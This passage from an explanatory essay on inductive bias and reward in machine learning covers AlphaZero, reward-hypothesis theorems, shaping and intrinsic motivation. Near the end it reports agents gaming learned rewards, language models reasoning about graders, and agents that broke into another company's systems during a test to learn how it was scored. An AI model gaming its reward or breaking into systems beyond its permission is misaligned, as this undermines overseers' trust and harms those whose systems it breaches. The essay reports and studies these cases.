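$$\frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In our example, about 1,800 examples are enough to be 95% confident that the error is below 10%. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 15,000. Fewer are enough here because the learner tries, on average, at most about $2^{240}$ networks before it finds one that fits. A network that is wrong at least 10% of the time has only about a $2^{-270}$ chance of getting all 1,800 examples right, so it is very unlikely that any such network the learner tries will fit them all.

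So a uniform distribution over weights is far from uniform over functions, just as giving equal probability to each *number* of ones favours some patterns of bits. The architecture also affects how strong the bias is. In deeper networks, Buzaglo and colleagues obtain a much better bound if each unit has an extra weight that scales its whole output, because setting that single weight to zero is enough to switch the unit off.

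The proof has two limitations. Nobody could make $2^{240}$ guesses in practice, and experiments with guess and check have used at most a few dozen training examples. We also don't know whether suitable narrow networks exist for real tasks. For ResNet50, an image network with an error of about 25% on the ImageNet photo collection, the bound would require that a network one-twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 weights, label the images correctly. Ebtekar and colleagues add that narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, but it is an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs.

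### The training algorithm

Ordinary training follows the *gradient*, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. When many settings of the weights fit the data, the details of the training algorithm can determine which one training reaches.

Suppose a traffic forecaster adds $w_1$ minutes of delay for each millimetre of rain and $w_2$ minutes for each set of roadworks. Its only data come from a day with two millimetres of rain, one set of roadworks and a five-minute delay, so any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent changes $w_1$ twice as fast as $w_2$, because the rain figure is twice as large, and stops at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. With the same model, data and starting point, an algorithm that always changes both weights by the same amount stops when each is 5/3. For a dry day with one set of roadworks,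 the first algorithm's weights give a delay of 1 minute and the second's give 1 minute 40 seconds.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose training algorithms ("optimizers") for such effects as well as for speed. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They compared plain gradient descent; AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately; and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for others. In each of ten trials, all three started from identical weights. The networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over the three tasks at the end because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. They also represented the digits in fewer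 dimensions.

In another experiment, the networks were trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Those trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, were accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some of their accuracy on earlier pairs.

Goldblum and colleagues think that architecture matters much more than the training algorithm, and point out that networks can generalise well even when trained without gradients. But they mostly study accuracy on new examples of the same kind, while Pascanu and colleagues mostly study other properties, such as how much a network forgets. The experiments with scrambled digits are also very small, and Pascanu and colleagues compare them to thought experiments.

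Pascanu and colleagues argue more broadly that an architecture determines which functions a network *can* compute, but training may never reach some of them. They accept the objection that changing the training algorithm is often equivalent to rewriting the model's weights in another form, but note that engineers who adapt a large existing model usually can't change its architecture and can still choose how to train it.

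### What AlphaGo Zero started with

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned only by playing against itself. It started from random weights, played 4.9 million games in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

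AlphaGo Zero has a network that looks at a position and gives a probability to each move, together with an estimate of who will win. The estimate is a value function, and the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move, the program runs a *tree search*, in which it explores possible moves and replies. At every step of the search it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

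where $Q$ is the average result of exploring that move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose there are only two moves and $c = 1$. The search has tried the first 80 times, with $Q = 0.50$ and $P = 0.6$, and the second 20 times, with $Q = 0.45$ and $P = 0.4$. The first scores 0.57 and the second 0.64, so the search tries the second again even though its results have been worse. After 1,600 tries, the search's choice of move is usually much better than the network's initial one. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner, which improves the next search.

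The program had some knowledge of Go from the start, which DeepMind listed in the same paper that described its learning as "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. It had the complete rules and a method of scoring finished games. Its network took in positions as a 19 × 19 image, to match the board. The program also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means, which gives eight versions of every position.

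Tree search contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's strength, though the paper doesn't list it as knowledge of Go because it works for many games. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a later and larger version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. With that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. The researchers also tested the effect of architecture by training networks of different designs on the same set of games. A newer type of convolutional network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more.

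Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish relied on chess knowledge that people had written into it, such as rules about king safety and pawn structure, but AlphaZero used none of it.

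AlphaZero was still given the rules of each game and inputs laid out like the board. Its designers also set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The learning method was general, but the designers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### Marcus and the bitter lesson

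In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objects to describing DeepMind's Go programs as "blank slates". He treats cognition as a function of four things: innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have minimal algorithms and no innate formats or knowledge. People had built tree search, convolution, the rules, the board and its symmetries into the Go programs. Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, since it had no built-in rules, tree search or representation of any particular game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick controls.

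He also argues that these programs had more innate knowledge of board games than people have. Nobody is born knowing the size of a Go board, but people can learn a new game quickly, play on a larger board, or try to lose on purpose. AlphaZero might have needed training from scratch for each of these.

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton drew what looks like the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that computing gets cheaper so quickly that general methods soon overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case adding such knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen reads it as a case against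 building in experts' knowledge of a domain and for relying on search and learning.

Someone also has to build in search and learning, so Sutton and Marcus could agree on everything AlphaZero contained and still draw different lessons from it. AlphaZero's parts are easier to assess separately, by looking at what later work did with each.

| Built-in part | Where it applies | What happened when researchers removed it |
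|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of the board | Go and some other games | AlphaZero did without them |
| Board-shaped output for moves | Games on a grid | AlphaZero did almost equally well with a plain list of moves, but learned slightly more slowly |
| Rules for use in the search | One game | A later program, MuZero, learned its own model of each game |
| Convolution | Images and other grids | Image networks with weaker built-in structure have largely replaced it |
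| Tree search | Many planning problems | MuZero kept it |

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the three board games and set a new standard on Atari games. MuZero learns to predict what matters for planning and searches with those predictions instead of the real rules. Marcus had thought handling both kinds of game would probably require more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's separate systems for them had. MuZero needed less knowledge of particular games, though it kept the tree search that the Atari system lacked.

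The table supports Sutton's case against domain-specific bias, since researchers removed most of it without lasting harm. It also supports Marcus's point that these systems aren't blank slates, since a general method for planning remained. Sutton doesn't seem to have wanted a blank slate either. Ebtekar and colleagues report that he warned against "building in how we think we think", but that his examples of success include networks with convolution and certain invariances. Marcus likewise calls convolution the prior that made deep learning work.

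They still disagree about biases that are broader than the rules of chess but more specific than search. Marcus proposes ten, including representations of objects, causality, and the continuity of things in space and time. He cites evidence that newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and that infants can track objects. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked the neural network researcher Yann LeCun about the list at a 2017 debate, LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate.

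Marcus accepts that his positive case is weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps over a wide range of tasks. One of his reasons for building things in does not depend on computing power. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error, so it benefits from what it knows at birth. A robot that can already walk when it leaves the factory has a similar advantage. Sutton's argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and a program can make millions of them, as in self-play.

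### How data can replace design

Learning without a built-in bias usually takes more data. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go without using the board's symmetries, and then beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. That version had used the symmetries and played 4.9 million training games. We can't attribute the whole difference in the number of training games to the symmetries, because the programs also differed in other ways, including how long they searched during training.

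Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network for image recognition, with a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into patches and learns which patches should influence each other. GoogLeNet did better on two small collections of images, and the transformer did better on the much larger ImageNet. This fits the idea that a restrictive design helps when data are scarce and limits performance when they are plentiful, but the transformer is also a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution.

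Engineers don't necessarily have to choose between the two networks. Goldblum and colleagues combined the networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination relied on GoogLeNet unless the data strongly favoured the transformer, and it performed well on both the small and the large collections. They had similar success with polynomials when they allowed high powers of $x$ but penalised higher powers more heavily. A learner with a soft preference like this can still reach the right answer if the preference is wrong, unlike the flood-predicting program whose language could describe only the oldest bridges.

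A neural network's design may take very little information to specify. Goldblum and colleagues cite an image network that was close to the best of its time and whose code fits in 280 characters. The code is so short partly because it calls on a large library of existing software, the kind of background information that Ebtekar and colleagues include in a learner's vantage point. Even so, the designers of such a network supply far less detail about images than Stockfish's developers supplied about chess.

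### What language models take from text

Modern language models are also transformers. Their architecture contains no grammar or list of facts, although it favours simple sequences before any training. In 2018 Marcus expected that understanding language would require innate operations on syntactic trees, which are branching diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together. Language models have since become fluent without having such operations built in. They learned from far more language than any child hears, so we can't infer from their success whether children could do the same.

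In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. When the model is later given a new problem, the weights from pretraining act as an inductive bias. The rule about the river crossing that treated three Mondays as special looked absurd. But if those Mondays fell in the school holidays, a model that has learned from text about school traffic may treat a similar rule as quite plausible: 20 minutes in the holidays and 50 in term time. This preference comes from what people have written about traffic, since the three records and the architecture are the same as before.

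In Marcus's terms, the text used in pretraining can count as experience or as innate knowledge, depending on whether we take learning to start before or after pretraining. He objects to calling evolution just another form of learning, because evolution produces creatures with prior knowledge. Pretraining similarly gives a model prior knowledge that it brings to a new task. Ebtekar and colleagues treat pretraining this way when they include a model's training data, or the weights that represent the data, in the vantage point from which the model starts to learn.

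The bitter lesson applies differently to AlphaGo Zero and language models. AlphaGo Zero improved by giving up records of human play, whereas most of the information in language models, including much about what people want, comes from human writing. But programmers didn't have to work out that information and write it down as rules, so language models still learn by a general method.

Such a bias can also come from sources other than human text. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network entirely on the output of random computer programs, so that it would approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. But the no free lunch theorems apply to this training too, so Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot be the only reason these networks generalise. The architecture and the training algorithm must already have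 favoured some ways of continuing a new sequence over others.

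## Supplying the goal from outside: reward functions

AlphaZero's designers gave it a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If they had reversed these rewards, the same network, search and training method would have produced a program that tries to lose. Reinforcement learning therefore looks like the clearest case of an optimiser whose goal comes from outside.

### Where the reward enters

A reinforcement learner repeats a simple loop. It observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a reward and a new observation, and adjusts its estimates before it chooses again. One common method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it makes the adjustment

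$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a route planner at the station estimates the ring road's value at −10. The drive to the ring-road junction takes 6 minutes, so the reward is −6, and the planner's best estimate from the junction onwards is −9. The sum of these suggests that the right figure was −15. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and no discounting, the planner moves its estimate halfway from −10 to −15, which gives −12.5.

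The task enters this formula only through $r$. If every reward were zero and every estimate started at zero, the estimates would stay at zero, and the planner would have no basis for choosing one road over another.

### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This extends Sutton's claim about what goals are to what an agent would develop in pursuing one. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels, for example, might have to learn to see, to remember, and to talk to people who are blocking the stairs.

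Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what Sutton's claim requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Their theorem needs five axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if the result is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
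- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same coin toss might replace either of them with C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

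The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show that preferences satisfying them correspond to a utility for each outcome. The fifth is new and requires a way to compare the strength of preferences without assuming numbers, which Bowling and colleagues provide using gambles. Someone prefers A to B as strongly as C to D if they are indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C.

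To illustrate the fifth axiom, suppose a commuter prefers an evening at the theatre to one at the office. If she must take the same train journey first either way, she may care less about the difference, or not at all, but she can't come to prefer the office. The journey must also weaken her preferences between all other pairs of evenings by the same factor.

The preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each single step $t$ such that the utility of taking step $t$ and then living through history $h$ is

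$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

and the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. For the high street in the earlier example of the two roads from the station, this gives −2 − 20 = −22 with $\gamma = 1$, and −2 − 18 = −20 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Bowling and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs.

Without the fifth axiom, we can still define a reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering the entire history, so it is much less useful to a learner.

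### A goal that no step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals that rewards on single steps cannot capture. In one example, an agent has two possible actions in each of two situations and should take a different action in each, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation.

Imagine a delivery robot that passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the rewards at the second. However we choose these four numbers,

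$$(L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2) = (L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2).$$

The acceptable routes are on the left and the unacceptable ones on the right. Since the two sides are equal, the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable routes are joint best, the unacceptable routes tie with them.

The goal violates the fifth axiom because the first turn reverses the robot's preference at the second junction instead of weakening it. If the robot turned left at the first junction, it should prefer right at the second, and vice versa. We can fix this easily by including the robot's last turn in the description of its situation, then giving it 1 point for turning the other way at the second junction. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel's group later resolved the example by adding this information to the state.

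Abel and colleagues tested how common these goals are by generating random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable ways to behave. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But a reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and for some tasks no single reward works in every environment, even though each environment has a suitable one. A designer may therefore need to know where the learner will work before choosing its reward.

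Limits and quotas cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest trips possible using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average.

| Plan | Average time | Average energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20 minutes | 12 | No |
| Half A, half C | 35 minutes | 8 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 30 minutes | 9 | Yes |

Plan C takes 40 minutes and uses 6 units. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit, but once it mixes each with C, it prefers the mixture containing B. This violates independence, so no reward can represent the firm's preferences exactly. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that such constrained goals don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that independence is too strict, since an energy budget is reasonable. Their theorem establishes which goals fit the reward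 hypothesis, but not whether these include all the goals people care about.

### What the learner still brings

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between goals that belong to the agent and goals that belong to its designer. An agent with its own goal can work out the reward from its own observations. If the goal is the designer's, the designer may see things that the agent can't, and sends the agent the reward as a number. A taxi firm's control room, for instance, might watch the whole city and send each car a score. The control room can even discount future rewards before sending the scores, so that the car doesn't need a discount rate of its own.

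In that arrangement the learner has no preference of its own about taxis, energy or time. It does have a built-in tendency to act in ways that raise its total score, and without that tendency the scores would have no effect. Whether this tendency counts as a goal is ambiguous in the same way as it was for the navigation app, which always aims at "whatever address is in the box". An external reward can supply everything specific about a goal, but the learner has to be designed to seek that reward.

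The learner also needs a way to describe its situation, and this description is harder to separate from the goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out that in most applications a designer chooses both the reward and the description. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to notice which cars are free. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to distinguish the routes that pass the café.

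Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's description and evaluation of the world both come from its goal. They define a goal as a preference over probability distributions of experiences, and two distributions belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally. They draw on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under one concept when they serve the same purpose.

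This is a good objection to the idea that a designer can first describe the world neutrally and then add a reward. Whether the description given to the robot at the two junctions should include the last turn depended on what we wanted the robot to do. But this doesn't show that every learner needs a description made for one goal. DeepMind's Atari system started from the pixels on the screen in every game and learned which of them mattered. A designer can supply a broad description that serves many goals, but the learner then has more to learn for each one.

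### When a bias and a goal trade places

Trainers often add extra rewards to encourage progress, which is called *shaping*. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe method in 1999. The trainer gives each situation a number called its *potential*, $\Phi(s)$, and adds

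$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, the cyclist would lose on the way out everything it gained on the way in, so a circle would earn nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that under standard conditions any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which first appeared in 2003, proved that we can get the same effect without changing the rewards. We add the potential of each situation to the learner's starting estimates for every action in that situation.

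An example with two planners at the station shows why. The potential at each place is minus our guess of the minutes remaining: −15 at the station, −9 at the ring-road junction and −20 at the market square. The first planner starts with estimates of zero and receives the extra rewards. The second starts with the potentials as its estimates and receives only the ordinary rewards. Each tries both roads once, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

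| | First planner (extra rewards) | Second planner (changed estimates) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting estimate for each road | 0 | −15 |
| Ordinary reward, ring road | −6 | −6 |
| Extra reward, ring road | +6 | none |
| New estimate, ring road | 0 | −15 |
| Ordinary reward, high street | −2 | −2 |
| Extra reward, high street | −5 | none |
| New estimate, high street | −3.5 | −18.5 |

Both planners leave the ring-road estimate alone and lower the high-street estimate by 3.5. Their estimates differ by 15 throughout, but both rate the ring road 3.5 higher than the high street. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on such gaps, so the two planners will behave identically. Wiewiora proves by induction that their gaps stay equal for as long as they have the same experiences.

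The extra rewards look like part of the goal, while the starting estimates are an inductive bias, but here they have exactly the same effect. Someone watching the planners couldn't tell which planner had which. A designer who wants a learner to treat the ring road as promising can use either one.

The exchange works only for extra rewards that come from a potential, which are the ones that leave the best policy unchanged. If we gave the planner 50 points for every visit to the market square, it would have a new goal. No starting estimate could reproduce this effect permanently, because experience would eventually correct the estimate. Wiewiora's result also concerns learners that store a separate estimate for each situation and action. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), shaping and starting values have the same effect only under unrealistically strict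 conditions.

Even where the best policy stays the same, the starting estimates can determine whether the learner finds it in a reasonable time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent must reach a target, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions if the estimates start too low. If they start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries something new, and in a predictable environment the time grows far more slowly. Experiments on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that even a perfect potential may not help much if the starting estimates don't suit it.

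*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, merges goals with priors more completely. It represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make its observations fit. Suppose a commuter's prior assigns probability 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late. The logarithm of each probability works like a reward, which is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, higher for arriving on time. Abel and colleagues mention a related proposal by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who define tasks by their distance from a desired distribution.

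The translation isn't perfect. A commuter who maximised the reward would arrive on time every day if she could, but one who only tried to match the distribution would deliberately be late one day in ten. A prior over observations that expresses a wish also has to behave differently from an ordinary one. After a week of late arrivals, an ordinary forecaster would lower the probability of arriving on time, whereas the active-inference commuter is supposed to keep it at 0.9 and change her route. We can write a goal in the notation of beliefs, but something in the agent must still determine which probabilities the agent revises in response to evidence and which it tries to make true.

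### Rewarding the means as if they were ends

Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add information about value to the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen when the same information is added to the reward by accident.

In their example an agent moves between three situations. We can picture the agent as a courier robot that waits for an order, climbs the stairs and delivers a parcel. Waiting has a reward of 0, each minute on the stairs has a reward of −1, and a delivery has a reward of 20. An order has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in any minute of waiting. A robot that does its job takes 102 minutes per delivery on average and gets a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a minute.

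Now suppose the trainer, knowing that climbing leads to deliveries, gives the robot +1 for each minute on the stairs instead of −1. A robot that delivers earns 21 every 102 minutes, or about 0.21 a minute. A robot that stops on the stairs and stays there earns 1 a minute, nearly five times as much. By the trainer's true standard, this robot scores −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as using a reward that is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, up to a change of scale and zero point. They prove that in their example, for any fixed weight on the value function, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward gets the worst true result if the final payoff is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough. Shaping with a potential wouldn't cause this failure. If the trainer gave the robot 2 points for stepping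 onto the stairs and took them back when it stepped off, the robot would still lose 1 point for every further minute on the stairs.

A machine that learns its reward from people's choices can easily confuse what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream. A common method of reward learning shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and assumes that they compare only the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this case, the reward learned from one-step clips equals the value function plus a constant,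 given enough data. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

This has happened, at least in video games. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in harder settings, such as a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient doing the first easy exercise because each success earns a reward and a cured patient leaves. Their strict definition of conflation probably won't hold exactly outside simple examples, though. The problem is likely when the agent can't collect the real payoff often and can stay in a promising but unrewarding situation.

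### Rewards the learner computes for itself

A trainer could try to avoid these mistakes by not specifying a task and instead using an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent calculates from its own observations, usually to encourage exploration or control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews the main proposals and sets out an agenda for finding out whether they could produce the kind of adaptability seen in living cells and insects.

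*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choice of action can influence what happens next. More exactly, it is the largest possible mutual information, in bits, between the action and the next situation. In the middle of an open grid, an agent that can move up, down, left or right has four possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it has only three possible outcomes, which gives 1.58 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment will therefore tend to avoid corners, whatever task it is later given.

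Another family of rewards is based on curiosity. The simplest version rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict, so the agent may stare at random static, which is always unpredictable. Rewarding *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions, avoids this because the agent can't get better at predicting static. But Belikov shows that other sensible measures have similar traps. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world can earn about 2.6 bits from each throw of a fair die, for as long as it keeps throwing. He calls this "camping on a toy". An agent rewarded for learning distinguishable skills can earn its reward by making tiny movements in different directions near its starting point.

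Belikov suggests combining rewards whose weaknesses differ, and putting agents in environments where camping is a disadvantage. In his first proposed experiment, predators use energy when they move, and low energy makes their movements weaker and less predictable. Food restores energy but earns no reward. A predator rewarded only for keeping control over its future would still have a reason to eat. A second experiment would connect many small agents, give each its own intrinsic reward but no group reward, and test whether they divide the labour. In the third, a low-level agent would first learn to move by following its curiosity, and a high-level agent would then choose targets for it. Belikov does not yet report results from any of these experiments.

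"Intrinsic" describes where the reward is calculated, but the agent didn't choose the formula, so in another sense the goal still comes from outside. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, also observe that an agent with intrinsic motivation is still maximising a single number, and that what it learns may be too closely tied to its current environment. An agent in the game *Minecraft* that maximises control over its surroundings might build a perfect wooden fortress in a forest and then find itself in a desert. They propose rewarding an agent instead for knowledge it can easily adapt, such as general building techniques. Such knowledge would probably transfer better to new environments, but the agent would still be maximising a number calculated by a formula they wrote.

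### Does a trained system come to want the reward?

So far we have treated the reward as the learner's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that this is usually a mistake. He thinks a reward shapes what a system does but does not normally become the system's goal.

His argument mainly concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or ignore it. It picks the rubbish up, and its trainer presses a button that gives a reward of 1. In a simple version of the method with a step size of 1, the probability that it picks up rubbish next time rises from 50% to 73%. The reward was used only to set the size of this change, and the robot never had to predict the reward or even represent it.

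Turner would call the robot a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chose pressing the button over tidying when it could do only one. He sees little reason to expect this, because the training strengthened whatever produced the tidying, most likely routines for recognising rubbish and carrying it to a bin. A robot that cared about tidiness and understood the button would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

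Turner disputes the argument that training systems for high reward should make them seek reward. He says training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the building, training favours "go to the red thing" as much as "get the reward". Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward policy don't show that trained systems will seek reward either, because they assume that the learner tries everything often enough. Turner notes that, under that assumption, a learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict.

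The argument is weaker for systems that predict rewards and plan to obtain them. Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, though he doubts that real systems resemble it. MuZero also uses predicted rewards to choose moves, but it predicts only the game, so it cannot plan to tamper with the scoring. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

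Language models raise a further difficulty because their reinforcement learning follows pretraining, a case Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed. Training can't strengthen thoughts about rewards in a robot that has never heard of them, but a language model has read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders before its first reinforcement. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and this raises its score, training will make such reasoning more common. This follows from Turner's own account of how reward works, and he has since raised his estimate of how likely reward-seeking is.

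*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. This is some evidence for the worry, but a test score isn't necessarily a training reward, and the agents may have regarded satisfying the scorer as the task. To tell whether they wanted the score itself or wanted to do the task, we would need to know whether they would complete the task as intended if they got no score for it.

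Part of the dispute comes from using "goal" for both target states and success metrics, which *Two notions of a goal* separates. A target state is what an agent steers towards when it acts, such as a tidy room. A success metric determines which target states the agent's learning process strengthens. If a robot's training stops before it goes to work, the reward no longer has any influence, and only the target states matter. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, acts on its target states while its learning process continues to change them. The designer directly controls the metric, but the target states the learner acquires also depend on its inductive bias, since many different targets would have earned the same rewards during training.

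### Where a reward is hard to supply

Anyone supplying a goal from outside has to be able to score the results. This is easy in Go, where a few lines of code can count the points, and fairly easy in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run tests or check a proof. Research plans and philosophical arguments are much harder to score.

In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

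Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage of the report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The coverage links this difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

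If that explanation is right, "reward is enough" could be true but of little help to an engineer, who still has to supply the reward. The progress on hard-to-score tasks suggests that some of what models learn from checkable work, or from human text, carries over. Engineers can also ask experts for scores, as METR did, but AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, and no panel of researchers could read that many research plans. The usual solution is to train a second model to imitate the experts' judgements and use its scores as the reward. However, experts tend to favour plans that look promising, so the second model may reward a plan just for looking promising, much as the trainer rewarded the robot for standing on the stairs.

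## Whether intelligence and final goals can be separated

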